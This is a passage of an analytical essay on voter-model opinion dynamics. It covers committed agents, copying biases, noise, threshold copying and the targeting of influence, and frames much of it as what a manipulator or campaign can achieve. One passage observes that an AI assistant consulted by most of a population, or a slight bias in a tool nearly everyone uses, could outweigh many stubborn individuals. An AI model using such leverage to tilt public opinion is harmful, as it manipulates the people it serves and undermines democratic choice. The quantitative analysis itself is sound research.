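A single committed red agent among a million others closes only a millionth of the remaining gap between red's expected share and 100% each round. But an evenly split population of N agents takes N ln 2 rounds on average to reach consensus by copying alone. In that time, one committed agent halves the gap, which raises red's expected share from 50% to 75%. This is true for any large N, because doubling N halves the agent's effect per round but also doubles the time to consensus.

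Converting every ordinary agent takes longer. Suppose all N ordinary agents start blue and there are Z committed agents. While j backward walks remain, the next merger or arrival at a committed agent takes about N/[j(j − 1 + Z)] rounds. These waiting times add up to about 1.64N rounds for one committed agent and 0.31N for ten. With 10,000 ordinary agents, that is about 16,400 and 3,100 rounds.

### Holding a few agents for a while

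Temporary commitment can also shift the outcome. Suppose someone keeps ten agents red for 100 rounds among 10,000 others who start evenly split. Zt/N is then 0.1, and red's expected share rises by 0.5 × (1 − e^(−0.1)), or about 4.8 percentage points. If the ten then go back to copying others, the share becomes a martingale again, so red's probability of winning stays about 4.8 points higher. By comparison, converting ten agents once, without keeping them red, adds at most 0.1 points.

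The difference comes from how many agents the ten convert. Over 100 rounds, ordinary agents copy them about 1,000 times, and slightly under half of those copies turn a blue agent red. This adds about 480 red agents, each with the same effect as any other convert.

People who never change their minds can also swing a vote. If nobody else is stubborn, fewer than one person in 2,000 can very probably decide an otherwise tied vote. Among a million evenly split people who each copy somebody once a week, about 390 people committed to red can raise its expected share by one point in a year. Neutral drift typically moves the share by only half a point in that time, so red's chance of a majority rises from 50% to about 97%. Converting 1,000 people once, as in the last section, gave red only a 58% chance after a year.

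### A single committed agent on a grid

Where people copy only their nearest neighbours, a committed agent can influence distant people only through those in between. *Does a single zealot affect an infinite group of voters?* (Mobilia, 2003) shows how far this influence spreads on an infinite grid. Starnini and colleagues note that "zealot" originally meant an agent who favours one opinion without being fully committed to it. Mobilia's zealot fits this definition because it still copies its neighbours but also switches back to its favoured opinion on its own.

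On a line, the zealot eventually wins over everyone within any given distance, and the remaining disagreement shrinks in proportion to 1/√t. The same happens in two dimensions, but extremely slowly, with the disagreement shrinking as 1/ln t. In three dimensions, the zealot's influence fades with distance and never reaches everyone, because a backward walk may never reach the zealot. Two backward walks may fail to meet in Holley and Liggett's infinite city for the same reason.

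In three dimensions, only about 10% of random walks that start just over three steps from an agent who never changes opinion ever reach that agent. In an otherwise evenly split population, people at that distance therefore hold the agent's opinion 55% of the time. For the weaker zealot in Mobilia's worked example, they hold it 51.7% of the time.

On a line, the total number of people the zealot wins over grows only as the square root of time, because most of its influence falls on neighbours who already agree with it. In three dimensions, the total grows in proportion to time. On finite grids, the time the zealot needs to affect most of the population grows with the population size N at the same rates as the consensus time without a zealot, so a network that slows consensus also slows the zealot's influence.

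### Committed agents on both sides

When Z₊ committed agents hold red and Z₋ hold blue, the population can no longer settle, because even if all the ordinary agents agree, one of them will eventually copy a committed agent on the other side. Red's share keeps changing, but over a long time it spends a predictable fraction of rounds at each value. These fractions form the stationary distribution.

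Braha and de Aguiar derive it from a balance condition. In the long run, the number of red ordinary agents must rise from k to k + 1 as often as it falls from k + 1 to k. For a rise, one of N − k blue agents must copy one of k + Z₊ red agents. For a fall, one of k + 1 red agents must copy one of N − k − 1 + Z₋ blue agents. If π(k) is the fraction of time with k red ordinary agents, then

π(k + 1)/π(k) = (N − k)(k + Z₊) / [(k + 1)(N − k − 1 + Z₋)]

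With one committed agent on each side, the right-hand side equals 1 for every k. All values of k are therefore equally likely, so red has a 5% share as often as a 50% share. *Local and global ordering dynamics in multi-state voter models* (2022) extends this flat distribution to any number of opinions with one committed agent each, and reports matching simulations on other networks.

With three committed agents for red and one for blue, the ratio becomes (k + 3)/(k + 1), so π(k) is proportional to (k + 1)(k + 2). In a large population, this is nearly proportional to x², where x is the fraction of ordinary agents who hold red. The area under x² between 0 and 1/2 is one-eighth of the area between 0 and 1, so red has a majority about 87.5% of the time, whether there are a thousand ordinary agents or a million.

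In general, for large N, the distribution is proportional to

x^(Z₊ − 1) × (1 − x)^(Z₋ − 1)

which statisticians call a Beta distribution with parameters Z₊ and Z₋. Its mean is Z₊/(Z₊ + Z₋), so on average ordinary agents divide as the committed agents do. N does not appear in the formula. What sets the long-run distribution is the number of committed agents on each side, not their share of the population.

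*On the Role of Zealotry in the Voter Model* (Mobilia, Petersen and Redner, 2007) confirmed this with simulations of 1,000 voters on a complete graph. With two committed voters, one per side, the share of voters holding a given opinion varied over its whole range. With 16, split equally, the share stayed closer to 50%, and with 128 it stayed closer still. Braha and de Aguiar's formula gives typical deviations from an even split of 29, 12 and just under 5 percentage points for these three cases. When 180 committed voters were divided unequally, the average share matched their division, so 162 against 18 gave an average of 90%. Results on a two-dimensional grid were close to those on the complete graph.

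Mobilia and colleagues also plotted these runs beside US presidential elections from 1876 to 2004, in which the winner's share ranged from 47.8% to 61%. They suggest that stubborn voters may be why so many democracies have small majorities. The similarity is weak evidence, since parties that adjust their positions to win over centrist voters would also produce close elections.

Copying among ordinary voters makes the larger camp's majority less secure. With three agents committed to red and one committed against it, each ordinary voter holds red 75% of the time. If ordinary voters copied only the committed agents, their opinions would be independent, and red would almost always have a majority among 1,000 of them. Because they also copy one another, they tend to hold the same opinion at the same time, so red has a majority less often. Braha and de Aguiar (2026), in *Majority Correctness in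 Social Networks*, prove that on a complete graph the majority still sides with the better-supported camp more often than a single voter does. In this example, it does so 87.5% of the time, compared with 75% for a single voter. In their simulations, hubs made voters' opinions more alike and the majority less reliable, while rings had the opposite effect.

### How long the balance takes

Mobilia and colleagues' equations imply that the expected share of the population holding the + opinion approaches its long-run value, Z₊/(Z₊ + Z₋), at a rate of (Z₊ + Z₋)/N per round. The starting opinions therefore matter for about N/(Z₊ + Z₋) rounds.

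| Committed agents, red v. blue | Average red share | Typical deviation | Time with a red majority | Waiting time, 10,000 others | Waiting time, a million others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 v. 1 | 50% | 29 points | 50% | 5,000 rounds | 500,000 rounds |
| 3 v. 1 | 75% | 19 points | 87.5% | 2,500 rounds | 250,000 rounds |
| 10 v. 10 | 50% | 11 points | 50% | 500 rounds | 50,000 rounds |
| 30 v. 10 | 75% | 7 points | 99.9% | 250 rounds | 25,000 rounds |

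If each person copies an opinion once a week, three committed people opposed by one would need about 4,800 years to impose their advantage on a million others. In the model, three people can usually command a majority of a million, but this has no practical use. Over periods much shorter than the waiting time, the gain depends on Zt/N, so the committed agents' share of the population matters. A manipulator with a deadline therefore needs more committed agents in a larger population.

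### When many people are already immovable

The main objection to these results is that real populations already contain many people who will not change their minds. If each side has 500 such people, alongside 10,000 others who can change their minds, adding ten committed agents for red raises red's long-run average share only from 50% to 510/1,010, or 50.5%.

Stubborn agents already on both sides also make the gain temporary. Without them, holding ten agents for 100 rounds raised red's win probability by 4.8 points, and the increase remained after the ten were released. With 500 stubborn agents on each side, red's expected share comes close to 50.5% after a few tens of rounds and then stops rising. When the ten go back to copying others, it falls back to 50% just as quickly. People who sometimes change their minds spontaneously weaken a campaign in a similar way, because they act like extra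 stubborn agents on both sides.

The objection is weaker for a close vote. A thousand immovable people hold the average in place, but they also limit the drift around it to about 1.6 points, so a shift of half a point raises red's long-run chance of a majority from 50% to about 62%. As a rule of thumb, changing the odds noticeably takes a number of new immovable people comparable to the square root of the number already there, or about 32 in this example. If a million people include 100,000 immovable ones on each side, adding ten more on red's side moves the average by 0.0025 points and raises red's chance of a majority to only 50.8%.

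These figures assume that people copy the new committed agents no more often than the old ones. Braha and de Aguiar consider a network where each ordinary person has few ordinary contacts but can also copy every committed agent. If each person has d ordinary contacts in a population of N, a source that everyone can copy has about N/d times the influence it would have on a complete graph.

In a hypothetical town of 10,000 where each person has 50 contacts and 500 people on each side never change their opinion, an ordinary person has on average 2.5 immovable contacts for red and 2.5 for blue. If everybody also copies a single red broadcaster as often as they copy any one contact, about once in 51 updates, the committed influence on each person becomes 3.5 against 2.5, and red's long-run average share rises from 50% to about 58%. The broadcaster has as much effect as 200 ordinary committed people.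 Dilution therefore depends on how often people copy the committed sources on each side, and an AI assistant that most of a population consults could matter more than a large number of stubborn individuals.

### Where to place committed agents

Position matters less for a committed agent than for a one-off convert. On the star of 10,000 agents, a one-off convert at the centre had about 10,000 times the effect of one on the rim. *Opinion control in complex networks* (Masuda, 2015) studies a star where each side has an outside source that influences one agent and whose opinion never changes. If both sources influence agents on the rim, each side holds half the population on average. If red's source influences the centre instead, red's average share rises only to two-thirds.

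The backward walks explain this figure. A walk at the centre is as likely to step to red's source as to the rim agent that blue influences. From that agent, it reaches blue's source half the time and otherwise returns to the centre. The walk is therefore twice as likely to end at red's source as at blue's. Either source may take a very long time to have its effect, but the delay does not affect the long-run average.

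Masuda also tested placement on larger networks. Blue's source influenced ten randomly chosen agents. Red's source influenced either the ten agents with the most contacts or ten chosen by a program, which swapped one agent at a time and kept each swap that raised red's long-run share. On the student network, where links run one way, a person's contacts are the agents who can copy that person.

| Network | People | Red's share, ten best-connected | Red's share, optimised ten |
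|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial network with hubs | 200 | 57.4% | 57.6% |
| Scientists who wrote papers together | 379 | 58.0% | 59.9% |
| University e-mail | 1,133 | 57.0% | 57.0% |
| Students' online network | 1,294 | 67.8% | 89.6% |

Where influence runs both ways, choosing hubs works almost as well as the full search. It does much worse on the one-way network, because a hub's many followers may not influence anyone else. The search required a complete map of who copies whom and assumed that blue would not respond, so a real campaign would probably gain less.

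Masuda describes a quicker procedure from Yildiz and colleagues, who choose the best position for one committed agent, then the best position for a second given the first, and so on. This works well because each new committed agent adds less than it would have added earlier, since it partly influences people whom the others already reach. For problems with such diminishing returns, a general theorem guarantees that the procedure achieves at least 63% of the greatest possible gain. Returns don't diminish for one-off converts, whose effects on the win probability simply add up.

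Opposing zealots can also weaken each other's influence, depending on where they are placed. On a line between two of them, the average opinion changes steadily from one end to the other, according to *Voting and Catalytic Processes with Inhomogeneities*. Mobilia and colleagues also placed two opposing zealots side by side on a two-dimensional grid, and the zealots' effects largely cancelled at a distance. The rest of the population spent most of its time near consensus on one opinion or the other, almost as it would have without them.

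A campaign may also have to decide whether to spend effort on people who resist it. *Zealotry and Influence Maximization in the Voter Model* (Romero Moreno, Manino and colleagues, 2020) considers people who refuse to copy red with some fixed probability. Suppose they make up a fifth of a well-mixed population. If the campaign has as much influence on the average person as 2% of the population has, it should favour these resisters only when they refuse less than about 17% of the time. With ten times the influence, the threshold rises to 75%. A small campaign should therefore concentrate on people who are open to persuasion.

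### Short and long campaigns

The best targets also depend on the deadline, because hubs are slow to win over. Brede, Restocchi and Stein (2018), in *Effects of Time Horizons on Influence Maximization in the Voter Dynamics*, work this out for a star whose centre has k contacts and one link to a committed source. The centre copies the source only once in k + 1 updates, and in between it keeps picking up opinions from the rim. If everyone starts blue, red's expected share after t rounds is about

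1 − exp(−t/(2k))

With 1,000 contacts, reaching 50% takes about 1,400 rounds, or 27 years at one copy a week. A person with only two contacts copies the source in a third of their updates.

Brede and colleagues then searched for the best ten targets in networks of 100 agents, starting from an even split and facing an opponent who had chosen ten targets at random. For a deadline of one round, the best targets were agents with very few contacts. For five rounds they were agents with a moderate number, and for 30 rounds they were almost exclusively hubs. Over a single round, the best targets improved red's share by at most 5% relative to a random choice. The targets that did best early lost ground later, and those chosen for 1,000 rounds fell behind at first.

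Over short periods, the best targets also depend on who already holds red. When few agents do, the best plan targets blue agents and avoids those the opponent also influences. When about 70% or more do, the best plan targets the same agents as the opponent. This slows the opponent's influence before it can spread, much as the two adjacent agents on the grid cancelled each other out. Over long enough periods, neither the starting opinions nor this blocking affects which targets are best.

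## What a slight bias in every exchange can do

Suppose that 10,000 people are evenly split between red and blue, and that they copy every red opinion they encounter but ignore one in a thousand blue opinions. Red then wins 99.3% of the time. To get the same chance from one-off nudges, someone would have to convert 4,933 of the 5,000 people who start blue. Slow consensus makes a bias in every exchange more powerful, although the bias needs thousands of rounds to take effect.

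### The biased voter model

The biased voter model adds a copying bias s to the basic rule. When a share x of the agents is red, an update on a complete graph adds a red agent with probability

x(1 − x)(1 + s/2)

and removes one with probability

x(1 − x)(1 − s/2)

The difference is s x(1 − x). A round has N updates, and each can move the share by 1/N, so the share grows by s x(1 − x) per round on average. Growth is fastest at an even split and stops at consensus, because the bias only matters when someone picks a neighbour who disagrees.

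Researchers model the bias in different ways. In Mukhopadhyay and colleagues' version, people who hold the favoured opinion reconsider it less often, as they might with a technology that works well. Sood and colleagues pick people who hold the other opinion to update slightly more often. For a small bias, the important quantity in both versions is the ratio of red's gains to its losses, which is about 1 + s.

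With s = 0.001 and 10,000 evenly split agents, red gains 2.5 agents per round on average. About 5,000 agents switch each round. Even without a bias, the number switching to red would typically differ from the number switching away by about 70, so neutral drift hides the bias almost completely in any single round.

### A gambler with a slight edge

Red's win probability follows from the gambler's ruin problem, in which a gambler bets one coin at a time until he has all the coins on the table or none. Here the gambler's coins represent red agents, and he has a very slight edge.

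Let W(k) be red's chance of winning when k agents are red. Updates that change nothing only take up time, so they can be left out. Of the switches that remain, a fraction p = (1 + s/2)/2 goes towards red and a fraction q = (1 − s/2)/2 goes away from it. The chance of winning from k is the average of the chances after the next switch:

W(k) = p W(k + 1) + q W(k − 1)

Since p + q = 1, this rearranges to

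W(k + 1) − W(k) = (q/p) [W(k) − W(k − 1)]

Each additional red agent is therefore worth slightly less than the one before, always by the factor q/p, which is close to e^(−s) when s is small. The first k of these shrinking steps form a geometric series, and all N of them must add up to 1. With k = xN, this gives

win probability of red = (1 − exp(−sNx)) / (1 − exp(−sN))

As s approaches zero, the formula approaches x, the neutral result. From an even start it simplifies to 1/(1 + exp(−sN/2)). In the opening example sN is 10, so red wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−5)), or 99.3%.

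Geneticists know this as Kimura's fixation probability. *Selection on metabolic pathway function in the presence of mutation-selection-drift balance* applies it to simulated populations of 100 and one million, with a starting frequency of 50%. The exponent in that paper contains 2sN instead of sN because the standard genetic model has half as much drift per generation as the voter model has per round.

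### Luck and population size

The bias and the population size enter the formula only through their product, sN. With s fixed at 0.001, red's chances are:

| Population | sN | Red starts with 50% | Red starts with 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 51.2% | 10.5% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 62.2% | 15.1% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 99.3% | 63.2% |
| 100,000 | 100 | practically 100% | 99.995% |

When sN is well below 1, luck decides the outcome much as it does without a bias. When sN is well above 1, the favoured opinion is almost certain to win from an even start. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues express the same result as an exponential fall in the disfavoured opinion's chance of winning as the population grows. Tanaka (2026), in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, finds a similar change from luck to bias deciding the outcome as populations of language models grow.

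A steady push has more influence in a larger population because consensus takes longer, and the push adds up in proportion to time while neutral drift grows only with the square root of time. In the population of 10,000, near an even split, the push amounts to 2.5t agents after t rounds, and the typical random change is about 71√t. The two are equal after about 800 rounds, at 2,000 agents each. Starting from an even split, either side must gain 5,000 agents to reach consensus, so most of the shift is still to come, and the push is stronger than drift from then on. In a population of 1,000, the push would need about 8,000 rounds to match drift, but neutral drift alone brings consensus after about 700.

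So the second premise of the argument, that slow consensus leaves the outcome open to small disturbances, holds for a lasting bias. Drift takes on the order of N rounds to produce a winner, the bias takes on the order of 1/s rounds to have a clear effect, and sN is the ratio of the first time to the second. Drift is so slow in a large population that even a tiny bias has time to act.

A bias also makes one-off nudges less effective. With sN = 10, converting one more agent to red at an even split raises red's chance of winning by only about a fifteenth as much as it would without the bias, since red is likely to win anyway. To restore even odds through one-off conversions, blue's supporters would have to reduce red to 693 of the 10,000 agents. In a large population, even a small minority can give red a high chance of winning. With s = 0.001, about 4,600 red agents give red a 99% chance in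 a population of either a hundred thousand or a million.

An opinion that starts with a single person usually still dies out. In a large population where everyone has the same number of contacts, its chance of winning is about s, so in this case about 999 out of 1,000 such opinions disappear.

The win probability rises smoothly with s, so there is no threshold here, but other kinds of bias can produce one. In *A Phase Transition for Opinion Dynamics with Competing Biases* (2025), agents sometimes misread their neighbours' opinions, and the majority flips once the error rate passes a critical value that depends on how the network's one-way links are arranged.

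### How long a bias takes

Since red's odds grow by a factor of about e^s each round when luck plays little part, going from 50% to 90%, or from odds of 1 to odds of 9, takes

(ln 9)/s rounds

or about 2,200 rounds for s = 0.001. The population size does not appear. A larger population makes red's victory more certain without making it any faster. It also makes the path more predictable: Mukhopadhyay and colleagues prove that the share follows the smooth curve ever more closely as N grows, whereas single runs with 10,000 agents scatter widely around it.

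Czaplicka and colleagues' full formula gives an average of about 3,200 rounds for the 10,000 voters to reach consensus, less than half the 6,900 they would need without a bias.

At one copy a week, 2,200 rounds take 42 years. Among a million people, a bias of one in 100,000 would give red the same 99.3% chance of winning, but red's share would take about 4,200 years to grow from 50% to 90%. For that growth to take ten years, the bias has to be about 0.4%, and for it to take one year, about 4%. In large human populations, a small bias is therefore limited much more by the time it needs than by the risk that chance defeats it. Software agents that copy once a second would need only 37 minutes at s = 0.001.

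Winning a close vote on a fixed date requires much less than 90%. Among a million evenly split people who copy once a week, a bias of 0.1% adds about 1.3 points to red's expected share in a year. Drift typically moves the share by only half a point in that time, so red's chance of a majority is about 99.5%. Even if blue starts with 51%, red has a majority a year later in about 72% of runs. Converting 1,000 people once, from that same 51% start for blue, gives red a majority in less than 4% of runs.

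### Bias on networks

On any network where everyone has the same number of contacts, each switch is a bet with the same slight edge, so the gambler's formula still holds, but the time taken can be very different. If the 10,000 people are arranged in a ring, with one unbroken block of red and one of blue, only the people at the two boundaries can switch. With s = 0.001, red gains one person every thousand rounds on average. Red still has a 99.3% chance of winning, but it takes about four million rounds to go from 50% to 90%.

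Hubs have the opposite effect. They hardly change the speed but make the outcome depend more on chance. Sood and colleagues show that once red's share is nearly the same among hubs as among everyone else, the bias raises that common share over about 1/s rounds. The win formula keeps its form, with the smaller effective population N_eff in place of N and the degree-weighted share in place of x. Their simulations of 1,000 agents, with a mean degree of eight and a long tail of hubs, agreed closely with the formula at biases of 1%, 2% and 8%.

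The difference can be large. One of their networks has 10,000 agents but an effective population of only about 1,230. With s = 0.001 and an even weighted start, red would win about 65% of the time on that network and 99.3% of the time on a complete graph of the same size. In the earlier population of a million, where one person in a hundred has 1,000 contacts, a bias of one in 100,000 gives red only a 55% chance of winning.

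A star with 10,000 agents has an effective population of about four. The bias of 0.1% then raises red's win probability from 50% to only about 50.05%, because consensus arrives before the bias has time to matter. Converting the centre of the same star to red raises that probability by 50 percentage points. A slight bias has little effect in networks where a few people have great power over the outcome.

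Sood and colleagues find that an opinion that starts with one person wins with probability proportional to that person's number of contacts, whether there is a weak bias or none. In the population of a million with s = 0.001, a new opinion wins about 0.2% of the time if it starts with a hub and 0.002% if it starts with anyone else.

### When only some people are biased

Few real influences reach everybody. Czaplicka and colleagues therefore divide the population in two. Unbiased agents who meet a different opinion copy it half the time, whichever it is. Biased agents copy the favoured opinion with probability (1 + v)/2 and the other with probability (1 − v)/2. If a share γ of agents is biased and they are spread at random, the ratio of red's gains to its losses is

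(1 + γv)/(1 − γv)

This is the biased voter model with s = 2γv, except that everything takes twice as many rounds because only about half of the meetings between people who disagree lead to a switch. The share of biased people and the strength of their bias affect the outcome only through their product, so halving the number of biased people while doubling their bias leaves the outcome unchanged.

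In the population of 10,000, s = 0.001 could mean that everyone has a bias of v = 0.0005, or that 100 people have a bias of v = 0.05, copying red 52.5% of the time and blue 47.5%. Either way, red wins 99.3% of the time. None of those 100 people is committed to red, and most of them switch between red and blue many times.

Since sN = 2vγN, and γN is the number of biased people, red's chance of winning doesn't depend on the size of the rest of the population. The same 100 people would give red a 99.3% chance among a million. But s would then be one in 100,000, and red's share would need 220,000 rounds to go from 50% to 90%, or 440,000 with the slower copying. As with a few committed agents, red would win far too late to be of any use in a large human population.

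The researchers checked the formula in simulations of 1,000 agents. When a tenth of the agents have a bias of 1%, the formula predicts that red wins 73% of runs from an even start, and the simulations matched this. The formula needs small corrections for sparse random networks. With an average of five contacts per agent, the effective population is five-sixths of N, and the bias takes about a third longer to act because neighbours agree more often than two people chosen at random.

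They then let the links depend on who was biased. In one set of simulations, they replaced links among unbiased people with links among biased people and kept the links between the two groups unchanged. The favoured opinion won more often and sooner. In another set, they replaced links between the groups with links inside both groups and found no significant change.

Czaplicka and colleagues conclude that a tightly knit biased group can pull a loosely knit majority toward its opinion. Differences in the number of contacts may explain much of this result. The first change gives biased people more contacts and unbiased people fewer, while the second leaves everyone's average the same. When a tenth of the people are biased and both groups have the same number of internal links per person, the biased people have 72% more contacts than average, which alone gives them more weight in the voter model.

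### Whom to bias

Petsinis, Pavlogiannis and Karras (2022), in *Maximizing the Probability of Fixation in the Positional Voter Model*, study which people a manipulator should bias if it can bias only some of them and the new opinion starts with one random person. When a biased person chooses a neighbour to copy, they give each neighbour who holds the new opinion a weight of 1 + δ instead of 1. The bias makes people more receptive to the new opinion but no more persuasive, which is roughly what a well-placed advertisement does.

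When the bias is very weak and influence runs both ways, it's easy to choose which agents to bias. Their contributions add up, so one can score each agent separately and choose those with the highest scores. An agent scores well if it often has contacts on both sides, because a bias makes no difference to someone whose contacts all agree.

For stronger biases the contributions interact, and the problem becomes NP-hard. The interaction appears even in a ring of four agents, where the new opinion wins 25% of the time without a bias. Giving two opposite agents a bias of 10% raises this to about 26.2%, and biasing the other two as well raises it to about 27.4%. The second pair adds slightly more than the first, so returns do not always diminish. The guarantee of at least 63% of the greatest possible gain, which applied to placing committed agents one at a time, therefore does not carry over.

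The best arrangement can also reverse as the bias grows. Petsinis and colleagues find that, on a larger ring, weakly biased agents do best side by side and strongly biased ones do best spaced apart.

They also compared simple rules for choosing whom to bias, using 100 real social and community networks with between 20 and 130 members. For a weak bias, choosing the people with the most contacts worked well, as did choosing people who together touch as many links as possible, while random choice did badly. For an extremely strong bias, covering as many links as possible was among the best rules. Random choice did poorly when the budget covered a tenth of the people, but typically achieved at least 95% of the best result when it covered half. The choice of whom to bias therefore matters most to someone who can reach few people, and hardly matters to the maker of a tool that nearly everyone uses.

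Choosing whom to convert is easier when the bias already favours the opinion being spread. Durocher and colleagues prove that the 63% guarantee does hold in that case, if the manipulator picks converts one at a time and takes the best available each time. If the bias runs against the opinion, no efficient method can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best result, unless many other problems thought to be hard also turn out to be easy.

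### The three kinds of influence compared

In an evenly split population of N people, a bias s pushes opinion as hard as sN/2 agents committed to one side. With s = 0.001 and 10,000 people, that is five agents. The table compares the bias and the committed agents with 100 one-off conversions, on a complete graph with an even start. The last two columns show the same influences in larger populations.

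| Influence | Red's expected share after 100 rounds, 10,000 people | Red's win probability, 10,000 people | Red's expected share after 100 rounds, a million people | Red's win probability, a million people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people converted once | 51% | 51% | 50.01% | 50.01% |
| Five people who never leave red | 52.4% | 100% | 50.025% | 100% |
| Bias of 0.1% in every exchange | 52.5% | 99.3% | 52.5% | practically 100% |

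In a population of 10,000, the five committed people and the bias have almost the same effect early on. In the larger population, the committed people's early effect is 100 times smaller, while the bias has as much effect as before, so it would take 500 committed people to match it. This is because every additional person who carries the bias adds to its total force, while the number of committed people stays at five.

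Unlike committed agents, a bias toward red has almost no effect until red has some supporters, and it cannot bring red back once everybody is blue.

Existing immovable people weaken the effect of a bias too. With 500 of them on each side, beside 10,000 people who can change their minds, a bias of 0.1% raises red's long-run average share only from 50% to about 50.3%, and its chance of a majority to about 57%. If the population grows to a million and the immovable people to 50,000 on each side, the average is still about 50.3%, but red's share varies a tenth as much around it, so red has a majority about 95% of the time. Adding five committed people to that population instead of the bias would raise red's chance of a majority from 50% to only 50.6%.

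## Whether the fragility survives in more realistic models

With pure copying, a bias of 0.1% toward one opinion leads 10,000 evenly split people to adopt that opinion 99.3% of the time, because nothing in the model opposes the bias. *Mean-field analysis of the q-voter model on networks* (Moretti, Liu and colleagues, 2013) explains that pure copying is exactly at the boundary between a phase in which populations settle on one opinion and a phase in which they stay mixed. Almost any change to the rule moves the model off that boundary.

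Besides copying each other, people think for themselves, resist opinions they hear from only one person, and return to old convictions. Each of these habits also shapes opinion, so the effect of a small influence depends on how strong it is compared with them.

### Changing one's mind unprompted

In the noisy voter model, agents copy as before, but each also switches opinion unprompted with a small probability *a* per round. These unprompted switches are the "noise". No state is absorbing, because someone can always leave a consensus. *Zealots in the mean-field noisy voter model* (Khalil, San Miguel and Toral, 2018) reports that a population of N agents spends most of its time near one consensus or the other if *a* is below 1/N, and stays mixed if *a* is above it. For a million people who copy once a week, the boundary is one unprompted switch per person every 19,000 years. Any realistic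 rate of unprompted switching therefore keeps a large population mixed.

A copying bias s then shifts the balance between the two opinions instead of deciding a winner. Unprompted switches add a(1 − x) to red's share x per round and remove ax, a net change of a(1 − 2x). The share stops moving when this cancels the push from the bias:

s x(1 − x) + a(1 − 2x) = 0

Near an even split, write x = 1/2 + y. The first term is then about s/4 and the second is −2ay, so

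y = s/(8a)

With s = 0.001 and a = 0.01, red settles at 51.25%. The table solves the equation without the approximation, for a large population and the same bias:

| Unprompted switches per person | At one copy a week | Red's long-run share |
|---|---|---|
| None | never | 100% |
| One in 10,000 rounds | every 190 years | 91% |
| One in 1,000 rounds | every 19 years | 62% |
| One in 100 rounds | every two years | 51.25% |
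| One in 10 rounds | every ten weeks | 50.1% |

The bias dominates only if people change their minds unprompted more rarely than about once in 1/s rounds.

Copying still magnifies the bias. Kazakevičius and Kononovicius (2025), in *Mean First Passage Time of the Symmetric Noisy Voter Model*, allow different rates of unprompted switching towards each opinion. In their model, red's long-run average share is the rate of switching to red divided by the sum of the two rates, so a 0.1% advantage in unprompted switching alone shifts that share by only 0.025 percentage points. The same advantage in copying shifts it 50 times as far when a is 0.01, because people copy many times between one independent decision and the next.

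When people switch opinion unprompted at a rate of a = 0.01, the effect of a one-off nudge on the expected share halves every 35 rounds, so it disappears in the long run. Committed agents have a lasting effect, but a much smaller one than in the basic model. Unprompted switches act like committed agents on both sides, and by Khalil and colleagues' formula, a rate of 1% among 10,000 people is equivalent to 100 committed agents on each side. Adding ten agents committed to red would win everybody over in the basic model, but here it raises red's average share only from 50% to 52.4%.

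A small bias can still decide a vote held on a fixed date. Among a million evenly split people who copy once a week, with a = 0.01, the 0.1% bias adds 0.8 points to red's expected share after a year, compared with 1.3 under pure copying. Unprompted switches also reduce neutral drift, to about a third of a point, so red's chance of a majority is 99.3%, almost the same as under pure copying. Converting 1,000 people once, instead of applying the bias, gives red a 54% chance, compared with 58% under pure copying.

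These figures assume that people change their minds independently, so their switches nearly cancel out. But news often moves many people in the same direction at once. If shared events typically shift red's share by two points in a year, the bias gives red a majority only about 65% of the time. A larger population doesn't reduce the effect of shared events, so I would trust the lower figure more for real elections.

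### When one contact is not enough

In pure copying, an agent's chance of switching is proportional to the share of its contacts who disagree with it. People may instead switch only after several contacts disagree with them. In the version of the q-voter model closest to this, an agent samples q contacts and switches only if all of them disagree with it.

With q = 2, whichever opinion is ahead tends to grow. Moretti and colleagues' equations for a complete graph imply that, in a population of 10,000, red's chance of winning rises with its starting share along a steep S-shaped curve centred on 50%. Red wins 97.7% of the time if it starts at 51%, but only 2.3% of the time if it starts at 49%. So a one-off conversion of 100 people to red in an evenly split population raises its chance of winning by almost 48 percentage points, compared with one point under pure copying. If red starts at 40%,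 the same conversion adds practically nothing.

Here, as on the star, consensus is fast and sensitivity to nudges is high, at least near a tie. Moretti and colleagues find that when agents require agreement in this way, the time to consensus grows only in proportion to the logarithm of N. For 10,000 people near an even split, that is about 20 rounds, compared with 6,900 under pure copying.

A copying bias, by contrast, loses most of its effect when q = 2. A bias of 0.1% toward red lowers the share that red needs for an even chance of winning only from 50% to 49.975%. Among 10,000 evenly split people, it gives red a 52% chance of winning, compared with 99.3% in the ordinary voter model. A red minority of 40% would still almost certainly lose, whereas the same bias would give it a 98% chance in the ordinary model.

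How far from a straight line must copying be for this to matter? Kitching and colleagues let q take any positive value, so that the chance of switching grows as the qth power of the share who disagree. If q is below 1, small groups persuade more people than their numbers would suggest, and the population settles at a mixture. If q is above 1, large groups have the extra influence, and the population tips one way or the other. A bias moves the settling point up, or the tipping point down, by about

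s / (4 |1 − q|)

At q = 0.99, which no experiment could distinguish from pure copying, a bias of 0.1% raises red's share to 52.5% and no further. At q = 0.9, the same bias raises it to only 50.25%.

Experiments disagree about whether small groups or majorities have extra influence. Starnini and colleagues report evidence for both and suggest that the experimental design matters. Studies that find extra influence for small groups typically involve people without strong prior opinions, while those that find it for majorities test people who already have an opinion, which is closer to the situation in these models. A Bayesian analysis of experimental data from 2015 favoured extra influence for majorities, but the result was barely distinguishable from a linear response. In a field experiment on Twitter, where bots controlled which hashtags users saw, a threshold model explained adoption better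 than a model in which each exposure acted independently.

### Critical mass

Where several contacts must agree, a few committed agents can no longer overturn an established opinion. They need a critical mass, and Kitching and colleagues' equations give its size. Let q = 3, let z be the share of the whole population committed to red, and let R be the total share of red, including them. Blue agents switch at a rate proportional to (1 − R)R³. The red agents who can still change their minds, a share R − z, switch back at a rate proportional to (R − z)(1 − R)³. The two flows balance when

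z = R − R³/(1 − R)²

The right-hand side has a maximum of 1/4, at R = 1/3. In a large population that starts out blue, red stalls at a low level if committed agents make up less than a quarter of the population, but takes over if they make up more, because no balance exists. With q = 2, the critical mass is about 17%, and a committed group of 10% wins over fewer than 2% of the others.

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) also found a figure of roughly a quarter among people. They recruited 194 participants online and assigned them at random to ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the members of a group met in random pairs, saw a picture of a face and typed a name for it at the same time. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Participants didn't know how large their group was and saw only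 their own and their partner's choices.

Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then introduced confederates who always used a different one. In each of five pairs of groups, this committed minority made up less than 25% of one group and 25% to 31% of the other. Below 25%, an average of only 6% of the other participants used the new name by the final round. At 25% or more, most of them adopted it every time, and uptake was between 72% and 100% in groups with 25% to 27% confederates. One pair differed by a single confederate, and most participants adopted the new name only in the group with the extra one.

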